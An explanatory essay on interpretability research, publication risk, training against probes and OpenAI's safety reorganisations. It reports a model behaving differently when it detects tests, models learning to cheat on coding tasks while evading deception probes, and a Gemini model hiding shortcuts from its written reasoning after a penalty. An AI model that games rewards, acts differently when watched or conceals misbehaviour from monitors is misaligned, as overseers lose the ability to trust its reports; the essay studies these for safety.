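In 2023, a commenter on Nate Soares's essay *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* knew of only two papers in which interpretability had advanced language models, both from the same lab. Most progress apart from scale seemed to come from trying changes and keeping those that worked. The commenter had begun to worry that this could change, because trial and error gets more expensive as models grow, which may lead researchers to look harder for insights.

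Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, thinks interpretability has already led to many improvements. Besides H3, he mentions a visualisation method that led to a record-breaking image classifier in 2013, and the discovery of "register tokens", which improved transformers for images. However, Potts counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability, and by that definition almost any improvement not found by blind trial and error would qualify.

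Surveys that use a narrower definition describe less practical success. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats using such findings to improve training algorithms as future work, and *Position* (2026), a paper on training dynamics, calls most work on models' internal mechanisms "fundamentally descriptive". According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), models that developers design to be easy to interpret typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks.

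Potts could not name a comparable success for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed it without studying the model's internal mechanisms. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in which interpretability did help in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly in tests of misalignment because it had detected that they were tests. Researchers compared its internal activity on prompts about being tested with its activity on prompts about real users, and subtracted the difference. The model then stopped treating the tests as tests, so Anthropic could measure its behaviour properly. Nanda says that ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models were no use for this.

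Detailed study of mechanisms, of the kind that found induction heads, helped people design faster models, while a much cruder method produced one of the clearest safety benefits. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but they are evidence against assuming that research motivated by safety will help safety most.

### Whether to publish

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (April 2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan concluded that the answer depends on the result. They advised researchers to compare how easily a result would advance alignment with how much it could advance capabilities. They recommended sharing results that could do a lot for capabilities with a few trusted people and organisations first, and publishing the rest widely, because publication brings criticism, recruits and collaborators.

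Under this test, another example of a known mechanism and a tool that only detects whether a model represents some concept both carry very little risk. A basic discovery about how networks work carries more risk because it might change how people design or train them. Hobbhahn and Chan add that nobody can take back a publication, and that a few results probably cause most of the good and most of the harm. A researcher who has published five minor findings without incident has therefore learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

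The test is sensible but hard to apply. Induction heads looked like a basic discovery from the start, so they might well have failed it. Hobbhahn and Chan also suspect that the most useful findings for alignment will tend to be the most useful for capabilities. If so, the test would often hold back the work that safety researchers most need to see.

Others wanted much more secrecy. The forum user who doubted that H3 would become the state of the art still saw H3 as a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research, but was unsure whether the benefits of secrecy would outweigh the harm to science. Soares supported interpretability research but wanted researchers to share the riskier findings only within a network of people who had promised not to use them to advance capabilities. Another critic admired Anthropic's work on transformers and was glad to have read it, but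 thought publishing it had probably done harm, and gave Hyena as an example. This critic preferred to recruit people through invitation-only workshops.

One argument for secrecy is that capabilities research is easier than alignment and has far more people working on it, so even a finding that could help both equally will mostly help capabilities. A forum user disagreed because one more way to make models more capable may add little if there are already many, whereas a single workable approach to alignment could be a huge help.

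Nanda, one of the main contributors to the induction heads paper, opposed secrecy in interpretability research. He accepted that the paper had affected capabilities research, but thought a large, open interpretability field was worth far more than avoiding an effect of that size. He argued that barriers to sharing would damage the field, and that openness could attract people who would otherwise work directly on capabilities. He also thought choosing a research topic mattered more than deciding whether to publish, because if publishing a result would do net harm, the researcher should usually have studied something else. He told beginners not to worry about this, since a first project is unlikely to have much effect of any kind.

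His argument depends on how many of the people drawn to an open field go on to do work that helps safety. The record since then is mixed, and by his later account much of the field spent years on ambitious projects with little practical use. But secrecy would probably have made this harder to discover, because outsiders would have had fewer results to criticise.

The main current survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), supports openness, saying that the risks of interpretability are a reason to use it responsibly, not to restrict the research. It would still withhold some detailed analyses. For example, if researchers publish the mechanism by which a model refuses dangerous requests, attackers could write requests that avoid triggering it. In some cases, a developer can deal with this danger by fixing the weakness before publication. Faster AI progress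 is a different danger, and such a delay does not prevent it, because competitors can still use the finding to build better models once it is published.

### Soares's argument about time

Soares rejects a common defence of alignment research that also advances capabilities, which is that it advances alignment more. He argues that some alignment work can't be sped up by adding people. In his example, aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four strands of 25 years each, in which every step depends on the one before.

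Suppose aligning powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be divided among many people, but the other 100 consist of four strands that each take 25 years, no matter how many people are hired. If powerful AI is 26 years away, there is enough time to finish the strands. Now suppose a research project completes all 900 divisible person-years but brings powerful AI two years closer. After 24 years, each strand is one year short, so researchers have done 996 of the 1,000 person-years and still can't align the system.

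A two-year acceleration changes whether the strands are finished in time only if powerful AI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. If it would have arrived later, the strands would be finished anyway, and if earlier, they would have been unfinished even without the acceleration. Nobody knows the date, but if every date in the next 50 years were equally likely, a two-year acceleration would reduce the chance of finishing the strands in time from 50 to 46 percent. Four weeks, the top of Christiano's range for the effect of ChatGPT, would reduce it by only about 0.15 percentage points. Research that greatly improved the odds of finishing the other 900 person-years in time could easily outweigh that reduction.

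Soares's argument depends on some essential work taking decades, however many people join in. He cites general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry as work that needed someone to think for years. He also suspects a field may have to replace its basic concepts several times, sometimes by waiting for a new generation. Someone who thinks, as Christiano does, that alignment is mostly a matter of testing and fixing real systems can deny that any essential work must take that long. Even if some would, AI systems that can do research might shorten it.

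Another premise is that the strands can progress without more capable models. Nanda's example from Claude Sonnet 4.5 is evidence against this for at least some safety work, because earlier models weren't good enough at noticing tests for anyone to study the problem properly. If work on a strand can't begin until a certain kind of model exists, building that model sooner doesn't reduce the time available for the work, unless it also shortens the interval between that model and a dangerous one.

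Soares also assumes that researchers won't get much extra time once powerful AI is close. He imagines a conscientious capabilities researcher who promises to pause at that point, when more people will want to work on alignment and will have a real system to study. Soares replies that others will make the same discoveries, secrets will leak, and some developers will persuade themselves it's safe to continue. Even if more researchers did join, they would help little with the 25-year strands. An enforced international pause would weaken his assumption about time, which may be partly why MIRI now campaigns for one.

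Finally, the research has to make powerful AI arrive sooner. It is doubtful that H3 did, since many groups were already looking for alternatives to attention that need less compute. Soares is less worried about theoretical work such as agent foundations, which he thinks contributes more to the long strands and is less likely to attract capabilities researchers. He concedes that such unusual research, if it speeds up AI at all, may speed it up a lot.

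A reader of his argument pointed out that most of the ways research might help alignment haven't happened yet, so people can reach any conclusion about whether a project does more good than harm. Researchers will tend to conclude that their own work does more good.

### Sorting research by its methods or its goals

Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, argues that alignment and capabilities are properties of AI systems, and that researchers get confused when they use the same words to classify research. Important discoveries often have effects far from their original subject, as when early physicists studied the motions of the heavens and found laws that also govern objects on Earth. A major advance in understanding neural networks would probably be useful in many ways too.

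Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely difficult, like Yudkowsky, may regard most existing safety research as useless or harmful, while Christiano defends work on RLHF. Most machine-learning research is neither capabilities nor alignment research, because it improves performance on a narrow task and is unlikely to affect general AI much. Counting all of it as capabilities research therefore exaggerates how far capabilities researchers outnumber alignment researchers.

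Ngo would instead look at how people do the research. He values attention to the worst case, rare and serious misbehaviour, especially when a model predicts that nobody will notice, and a scientific approach that explains what goes on inside the model. He compares most current machine learning to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied only what animals and people did and refused to speculate about their minds. Psychologists eventually found that they couldn't explain language or complex animal behaviour this way. Ngo considers scientific research on the worst case the clearest example of alignment research and engineering to improve average performance the clearest example of capabilities research, with everything else in between.

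By Ngo's criteria, the induction heads paper is only partly alignment research. It explains a mechanism inside the model, but it measures how well models predict text on average and has little to do with rare misbehaviour. Ngo would value the explanation of the mechanism most, but that explanation also helped Fu and colleagues design H3. His criteria may identify research that is worth doing for safety, but they don't exclude work that also improves AI designs.

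A commenter on Ngo's proposal preferred a simpler rule that classifies research as alignment or capabilities by whether its main goal is to make AI aligned or more capable. Researchers usually state their goals, and can judge them more easily than the long-term effects of their work. This rule would put the induction heads paper under alignment and H3 under capabilities, even though the paper contributed to H3.

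Ngo objected to defining alignment research by its motivation, because a company could then train a more powerful model and call it alignment research if it planned to study the result. He added that someone who simply wants to know how neural networks work would not count as an alignment researcher. Ngo thinks such curiosity has produced many of the greatest discoveries in science. His example was Chris Olah, a senior contributor to the induction heads paper, who he believes has done more for alignment than almost anyone. Another participant thought Olah's work was nearly irrelevant to alignment and blamed this on its motivation.

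Ngo also feared that money would go to people who professed the right beliefs. The commenter agreed that this would be bad and said funders should judge a proposal by whether the research seems useful for alignment, whatever the researcher's intentions. But that requires predicting the effects of research, which Ngo thinks is very difficult.

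## Interpretability as a training tool or as an independent test

Published interpretability findings can help other people design new architectures, as the work on induction heads did. A developer can also apply interpretability tools to a model it is still training. Suppose a tool can detect when a model is lying. The developer could run it on the finished model and refuse to release the model if it lies, or run it during training and penalise every lie it detects. If the penalties work, they build honesty into the model, but the developer may then have no reliable way to check that they worked.

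### Intentional design

In February 2026 Tom McGrath, a co-founder of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued for using interpretability tools in training. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, he describes current practice as expensive guesswork. Developers train a model, test it, adjust the data or the rewards and train again, without seeing what the model learns from each example. It usually learns more than they intended. McGrath proposes an approach he calls intentional design, in which developers look at what each example would teach and let the model learn only part of it.

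He illustrates it with a text in which a model does simple maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would improve the model's maths, but it would also make the model talk like a pirate all the time. Goodfire first calculates the gradient, which shows how the model's internal activity would have to change to make the text more probable. It then uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits this activity into features that people or other models can label. Each feature j gets a score:

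$$s_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}z_{j,t}\,(d_j\cdot g_t)$$

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, z is how active the feature is at token t, d is the feature's direction in the model's internal activity, and g is the gradient at that token. A large score, positive or negative, means training on the text would strongly affect the feature. A feature that is never active scores 0. The pirate text affected features for maths and pirate speech, but also features for encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So".

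A user who is tired of the pirate talk could then choose which of these lessons to keep, or a language model could choose by applying a written list of principles to every example. Finally, an algorithm changes the weights of the model being trained so that it learns only the chosen lessons.

This last step is the hardest. Deleting the pirate part of each update doesn't work for long, because training on the text still rewards pirate speech and the model learns it another way. McGrath says other algorithms avoid this problem, although Goodfire's can only shape fairly simple behaviours so far.

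Li and colleagues found that two models learned different values from the same alignment training examples. If the method works for more complicated behaviours, it could solve this problem by letting a developer see which values a model is about to learn from the examples and choose between them.

### An experiment on false claims

Goodfire's main experiment so far uses a simpler method than selecting lessons from individual texts. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used interpretability tools to supply the reward for reinforcement learning, to try to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

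Prasad and colleagues started with a version of Google's Gemma 3 that has 12 billion weights, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers on subjects such as law and biology. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and searched the web to check whether they were true. The team used the results as labels to train probes, small networks that read a model's internal activity. One probe found the claims in an answer, and another estimated how likely each claim was to be false.

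When a claim looked false, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections, and Prasad and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Gemma to earn high scores. They multiplied each score by ratings for clarity and relevance, so that Gemma could not do well by writing nonsense that the probes scored highly.

The probes that set the reward read the internal activity of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed text written by the version being trained. The version being trained could therefore raise its score only by changing what it wrote, not by changing its own internal activity.

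The complete system made 58 percent fewer false claims than the original model. It generated 32 possible responses to each suspect claim and used the probes to choose the best. Of the 58 points, 35 came from inserting corrections while Gemma was still writing, which seems to have made it more careful for the rest of the answer. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, and only 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims without help. When Prasad and colleagues left the corrections out of the text that Gemma continued from, the reduction fell to 31 percent. The original Gemma, with no extra training, achieved about the same reduction when it had the same monitoring and inserted its corrections. Much of the benefit therefore came from checking the model's claims while it was in use, and less from what the model learned in training.

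The probes also missed 44 of every 100 false claims the trained model made. Of the 56 they caught, the model corrected about 12, retracted 20 and mishandled 24.

Even so, the method is attractive because it is cheap. Running the probes over the first 300 steps of training cost about $3,818, whereas using Gemini with web search to set the reward would have cost about $344,000. Without inserted corrections, Gemma made 63.4 factual claims per answer after training and 63.6 before, so it did not become more truthful by saying less. Its scores on standard tests hardly changed.

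The final grading was not a fully independent test, because Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the data for the probes and graded the results. If Gemini consistently mistakes some kind of false claim for a true one, the probes could have learned the same mistake and passed it on to Gemma, and the grading would not have revealed it. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by checking labels by hand.

### How training can spoil a test

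Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts would produce some better thoughts and some bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz later called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes the problem as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once it becomes a target.

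A simple calculation shows what a developer could lose. Suppose 10 percent of models are unsafe, and a test flags 80 percent of the unsafe ones and 5 percent of the safe ones. Of 1,000 models, 100 are unsafe, and 20 of those pass. Of the 900 safe models, 855 pass. A model that passes is therefore unsafe with probability 20/875, or 2.3 percent. In general,

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{u(1-d)}{u(1-d)+(1-u)(1-f)}$$

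where u is the share of models that are unsafe, d is the share of unsafe models that the test flags, and f is the share of safe models that it flags by mistake.

Now suppose the developer trains on the test, and afterwards it flags only 5 percent of unsafe models, the same as for safe ones. Passing then tells the developer nothing, and the risk is whatever training has made it. If training has also made most models safe, this could still be a good bargain:

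| Effect of training on the test | Unsafe models | Unsafe models flagged | Risk after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because the test stays out of training | 10% | 80% | 2.3% |
| Spoils the test and makes no model safer | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Halves the number of unsafe models and weakens the test | 5% | 50% | 2.7% |
| Spoils the test but makes most unsafe models safe | 2% | 5% | 2.0% |

If training makes the test useless, training has to remove more than three quarters of the unsafe models before the developer is better off. The dispute is mostly about how much training lowers the share of unsafe models from 10 percent and how much it weakens the test.

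The developer also can't tell from the test results whether training made the models safe or only ruined the test. The test flags 12.5 percent of all models before the developer trains on it. That figure drops to 5 percent if training makes every model safe, but it also drops to 5 percent if training ruins the test without making any model safer.

### Google's accident

Google came across a real case of this while developing its Gemini 4 models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to this written reasoning.

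*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would therefore have thought that the penalty was working.

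If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26 percent, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a similar run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to leave more shortcuts unmentioned, though it doesn't explain why shortcuts became more common.

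The run was small and not part of any model that Google released. Google could measure the damage because it could also detect shortcuts by looking at the solutions. A developer that relied on the written reasoning alone would have seen only the improvement. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Replies from McGrath, Nanda and Byrnes

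McGrath accepts that careless training against a probe teaches the model to fool it, but says that fairly simple precautions, such as running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, have worked so far. In the hallucination experiment, the probes that set the reward chose equally good corrections whether they ran on the frozen copy or the trained model. This is encouraging, but the comparison used a single training run, and Prasad and colleagues say that further training might change the result. The probe that detected false claims also kept working, but this is weaker evidence because the reward never depended on it.

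McGrath's other reply is to use some interpretability tools for training and different ones for testing. Training tools run constantly, so they have to use little compute, but a final test can be slow and use much more because a developer needs to run it thoroughly only once before release. He would train with tools like sparse autoencoders and test with more powerful ones, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating a model's internal activity.

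Training with some tools and testing with others works only if the testing tools keep working when the training tools fail. Suppose training cuts the share of unsafe models from 10 to 5 percent but makes the tool used in training useless. If a separate tool still flags 80 percent of unsafe models, a model that passes has a 1.1 percent chance of being unsafe. If the separate tool fails too, the chance is 5 percent, compared with 2.3 percent if the developer had used the original tool only for testing. McGrath admits that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so they could fail together. He wants extensive testing of any such scheme before a company uses it on its most advanced models.

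Nanda, whose team has worked on using model internals in training, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that researchers should find out how well this works before ruling it out. All training rewards some imperfect measure of good behaviour. Researchers already accept such measures of a model's outputs, and he sees no reason in principle to forbid them for its internal activity. Some goals may even be easier to specify using internals. For example, a developer might want to reward a model for behaving well for the right reasons, and not just because it knew someone was watching.

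He also doubts that interpretability yet provides much of a test to spoil. When he wrote, he knew of no lie detector he trusted, and he regarded the use of interpretability in companies' safety reports as experimental. In the calculation above, a test that flagged only 20 percent of unsafe models would reduce the risk from 10 to 8.6 percent, so a developer would lose little by ruining it. However, this is a better argument for researching the method now than for using it later, because developers will have more to lose if the tools improve, as Nanda hopes.

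Nanda worries less about training against one fixed probe, because the developer can probably train a new probe on the finished model. He worries more about repeatedly replacing the probe during training, which may produce a model that no probe can read. He also expects less trouble when the model can solve its tasks honestly, because evading a probe for dishonesty would then earn it little extra reward. If only dishonest solutions earn the reward, training will strongly favor evading the probe.

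A critic answered that training on internal activity differs from training on behaviour because it leaves developers nothing further to check. A developer who trains on a model's behaviour can still check its reasoning, and one who trains on its reasoning can still check its internal activity. Nanda replied that internal activity can be tested in more than one way. If simple probes fail, more complex ones may still work, and if a probe for one concept fails, probes for other concepts may still work.

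The critic also feared that companies would adopt any useful technique until someone proved it harmful. Nanda thought this unlikely to happen soon because adding such tools to a large company's training system would be a great nuisance, though another reader estimated that adding them would take a few days.

Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models, but his *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* argues for an exception in the brain-like AI he studies. His example is Sympathy Reward, the human pleasure in believing that a friend is happy. Because this reward depends on what a person is thinking, it amounts to a kind of training on interpretability.

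He thinks this can work because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. The reward changes what a person wants, while experience corrects what the person believes, so the reward puts no direct pressure on the beliefs that trigger it. But in a language model, the same training can change everything at once.

Byrnes later added that the separation gives only partial protection. If a brain-like AI happened to deceive someone without setting off the detector, training would still make it more likely to do so again. He also says the brain's own version is unreliable, since people sometimes learn to avoid noticing feelings in others that would upset them. He calls the idea only "not-obviously-doomed", and it doesn't help companies whose systems are language models.

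### When training against a probe works

The argument continued in March 2026, when a post predicted that aligning deep-learning systems would probably come to depend on training of this kind. In July Goodfire announced a private trial of Silico, a training platform that it had used to repeat the hallucination experiment, and people raised the old objection again. A review posted on LessWrong that month tried to define when the technique is acceptable.

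The effect of training with a probe depends largely on how training uses it. Some methods calculate which changes to the model's internal activity would lower the probe's score, then make those changes, which directly pushes the model to become unreadable. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) proves that the usual reinforcement learning methods for language models do not apply this direct pressure. They make whole responses more or less likely according to the reward, and do not directly push the model to produce the same response with different internal activity. They can still apply indirect pressure, because they also favour any dishonest response that the probe misses.

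Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on programming tasks where models could cheat. They penalised responses that a deception probe flagged, and also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour, as developers do in RLHF. When both penalties were strong enough, all four models they studied could learn to solve the tasks honestly, and did so as often as models with no incentive to cheat. With weaker penalties, training sometimes produced models that still cheated but no longer triggered the probe.

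Gupta and Jenner found in a different experiment that models learned to evade probes even though training applied only indirect pressure. But they had deliberately rewarded the models for harmful answers that the probes missed, so no honest strategy could earn a high reward. In Goodfire's experiment, an honest strategy was easy to find, since Gemma could correct a claim when it had the right information and retract it otherwise. The two results fit Nanda's view that probes are safer to train on when the model has a good alternative to evading them. They are also a reason for caution about the hardest alignment problems, where nobody knows whether training will find an honest strategy.

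Taufeeque and colleagues also found that a probe can fail even if the developer keeps it out of training. They measured how often general-purpose deception probes scored a dishonest example higher than an honest one, where guessing would give 50 percent. Before training, the figure was about 99 percent. After ordinary reinforcement learning in a setting that rewarded cheating, with no probe-based penalty, it fell to between 38 and 66 percent. Adding such a penalty did not make the drop larger.

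A new probe trained on examples from the finished model detected the cheating perfectly, so the information was still in the model. But training a new probe requires examples the developer already knows are dishonest. The researchers had them because they could see when a model had cheated on a programming task. A company that wants to know whether a model is hiding its real goals usually has no such examples.

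### Deciding which tests to leave out

The July review concluded that developers may train on any measure, including internal activity, as long as the final check uses other measures that were kept out of training and don't fail in the same way. To follow this rule, a developer has to decide before training starts which tools will shape the model and which will not. It also has to find out whether training on one tool damages another, which it can do on smaller models. Leaving a test out of training is therefore a design decision, even though it keeps part of the safety work separate.

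The rule also gives a reason to be stricter about written reasoning than about probes. A developer that spoils one probe can often train another on different data or a different layer of the network. But a model produces only one written explanation of its reasoning for each answer, which people can read without special tools. If training makes that text misleading, adding a second monitor won't help, because it relies on the same text.

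A company can undermine a test without using it as a reward, by retraining until a model passes. Suppose 10 percent of training recipes always produce unsafe models and the rest always produce safe ones. If a model fails, the company trains another with the same recipe and a different random start, and it releases the first model that passes. As before, the test misses 20 percent of unsafe models, independently on each attempt. With up to three attempts, an unsafe recipe has a 49 percent chance (1 − 0.8³) of producing a model that passes, and a safe recipe almost always produces one. The risk that a released model is unsafe is then 5.1 percent, compared with 2.3 percent when only one attempt is allowed. With no limit, every recipe eventually produces a model that passes, so the risk is 10 percent, the same as without the test.

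The guesswork that McGrath complains about is similar, since developers who adjust a training recipe until the model passes a test are also selecting for models that pass. They select among far fewer possibilities than reinforcement learning does, so the test probably stays reliable for longer, but it still becomes unreliable eventually. A company that takes a failed test seriously would look for the cause, change the recipe, and check the next model with a test it had not yet used.

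## OpenAI's safety teams: separate groups, then a merger with research

A developer that keeps some tests out of training needs people who can protect those tests and delay a model that fails them. Those people can work in the group that trains the model or in a separate one. OpenAI has tried both. Since 2023 it has set up and closed several safety teams, and in July 2026 it put its safety staff under an executive who is also responsible for research.

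### Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. The team would work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, which OpenAI admitted it had no way to control. The company said reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would not be enough, because people couldn't reliably judge such a system. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the main technical problems within four years. OpenAI planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. The team would also train misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods could detect them.

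Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead the InstructGPT project, led the superintelligence alignment team. Other staff continued to work on the safety of current products. OpenAI called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and invited experts who had never worked on alignment to apply. The team therefore had its own people and goal but used the same methods as the rest of the company.

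OpenAI also promised to spend 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far on the problem, over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people who knew the team's work and said it never got close to this amount. Senior managers also routinely refused the team's requests for extra processors between quarterly budgets. One of these people said nobody had defined how to calculate the 20 percent, so it could have meant 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth.

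Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and therefore promised the team 20 units by July 2027. The team lasted ten months. By then, about 4 units would have been due if OpenAI had planned to deliver them evenly, but almost none if it had planned to deliver most of them in the fourth year. The 20 units would also have become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew, falling to 2 percent if it had 1,000 units by 2027. The refused requests are therefore better evidence than the missing 20 percent that the team had too little support.

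In November 2023 Sutskever, who was on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever left the board and never went back to work at OpenAI. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power got worse after this. The team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

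Sutskever's departure became official in May 2024. Leike resigned two days later, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI told the remaining 25 or so members that it was closing the team and moving them to other jobs. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that they wanted "harmony of safety and capabilities". They put more weight on testing the models under development than on theories about how to make future models safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were still at OpenAI by August.

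### Mission Alignment and the merger

In September 2024 Altman announced a team called Mission Alignment, under Joshua Achiam. Gizmodo describes it as the apparent successor to Superalignment, but it was much smaller, and its job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI closed it in early 2026 and moved its seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist" and resigned in July.

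OpenAI merged its safety teams with research that same month. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, already a vice president of research and the head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain temporarily replaced him, reporting to Glaese.

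*OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026) quotes Chen's reasons from a report by the magazine Wired, which obtained the memo. Chen said OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them after much shorter intervals, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. Chen also told Wired that safety staff should have earlier and more direct influence on decisions about models, products and launches.

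According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, the merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

Faster releases are a reason to involve safety staff early, because a team that sees only the finished model has less and less time to examine it. Faster releases also put more pressure on everyone to approve the model. Gizmodo offers two readings of the merger. The generous one is that a young industry is still working out where its safety checks belong. The less generous one is that OpenAI is cutting checks to release products faster, though Gizmodo says there is no direct evidence of this.

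### Whether OpenAI closed the Preparedness team

OpenAI also had a Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause or help cause catastrophes, and designed safeguards. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate parts of the work, such as biology and cybersecurity.

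OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all of whom reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

As Constantin points out, both sides describe much the same division of work but disagree about whether the people doing it are still a team. The dispute is partly about the word "team", but some risks do cross the boundaries between subjects. For example, a model might use its hacking skills to steal data on dangerous viruses, and specialists in biology and in cybersecurity could each assume that the other group was checking for this. Constantin complains that no single team now has an overall view of the risks. Jain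 does oversee all three subjects, but she is also responsible for the rest of OpenAI's safety systems.

OpenAI hired a Head of Preparedness earlier in the year, and that person was still in the job in July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. In the August statement, the spokesperson named Jain but did not mention this post. Knowing whether anyone below Jain still has authority over all the catastrophic risks would be more useful than knowing whether OpenAI calls the group a team.

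Brockman defended the change in much the same terms Chen had used for the merger. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, he said that advances in the company's technology called for "more robust" safeguards and that the new structure would integrate research, safety, security and model development more deeply.

### Arguments for merging and for separate teams

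Safety staff who work with the people training a model can change it while changes are easy to make. If they attend the planning meetings, they can object to a reward that encourages cheating before anyone trains on it. If they first see the finished model, the company has already paid for the training and will be reluctant to repeat it. Some safeguards are available only early on. O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter, for instance, has to run before pretraining begins.

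Close contact also tells safety staff things they might not otherwise know, such as which data went into a model and what it did when training went wrong. Separation can keep people from knowing even about the safety work itself. A former OpenAI employee complained in 2025 that details of safety procedures were so siloed that it was hard to tell what the company had promised to do or whether anyone had done it.

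Superalignment's history is also evidence against separate safety teams, or at least weak ones. The team had a famous leader, a public promise and a subject that OpenAI called vital, but it still had to ask the rest of the company for processors. Its members might have done more research inside a group that already had processors.

But the same history is a reason to give a separate team a budget that others can't withhold. The team's problem was that it depended on managers with other priorities, and a merger makes that dependence permanent. If the safety and research teams each have their own leader, a dispute about a launch goes to someone above them both, whereas a shared leader can settle it without the chief executive ever learning that anyone objected.

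Richard Ngo's comparison of AI safety with computer security supports having a separate safety team. Every programmer could in principle be responsible for security, but in practice it usually takes a team that puts it first. He expects the same in AI, where there is a lot of pressure to trade worst-case performance for better average performance. A manager notices a missed launch date immediately, but a rare failure may never happen, or may happen only after the manager has changed jobs.

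However, security teams usually set rules, review designs and attack the finished product, while ordinary programmers do much of the work of making it secure. Ngo's comparison is therefore a good argument for having a team whose main job is safety, but not for keeping that team away from the people who build the models. Criminals also keep attacking the systems that security teams protect, so managers regularly see the damage that neglect causes. AI safety teams often lack this advantage, because managers don't get such reminders from a model that misbehaves only when nobody is watching.

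### The Columbia investigation

Older kinds of engineering have had this argument too, sometimes after fatal accidents. In January 2003, insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Sixteen days later, the shuttle broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam.

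The shuttle's design requirements did not allow foam to come off and hit it. But foam had hit the shuttle on many earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not get them. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although the usual rule in such work is that someone must prove it is safe. NASA's safety staff, whom the Board described as "present but passive", attended the meetings but went along with the analysis instead of challenging it.

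The Board found that the safety organisations supporting the shuttle programme got most of their money from that programme, which made it harder for them to give independent advice. The worry about OpenAI's merger is similar. But the Board also found that system safety engineering, which traces how parts of a design could fail together, was cut off from mainstream engineering and too weak to affect the design.

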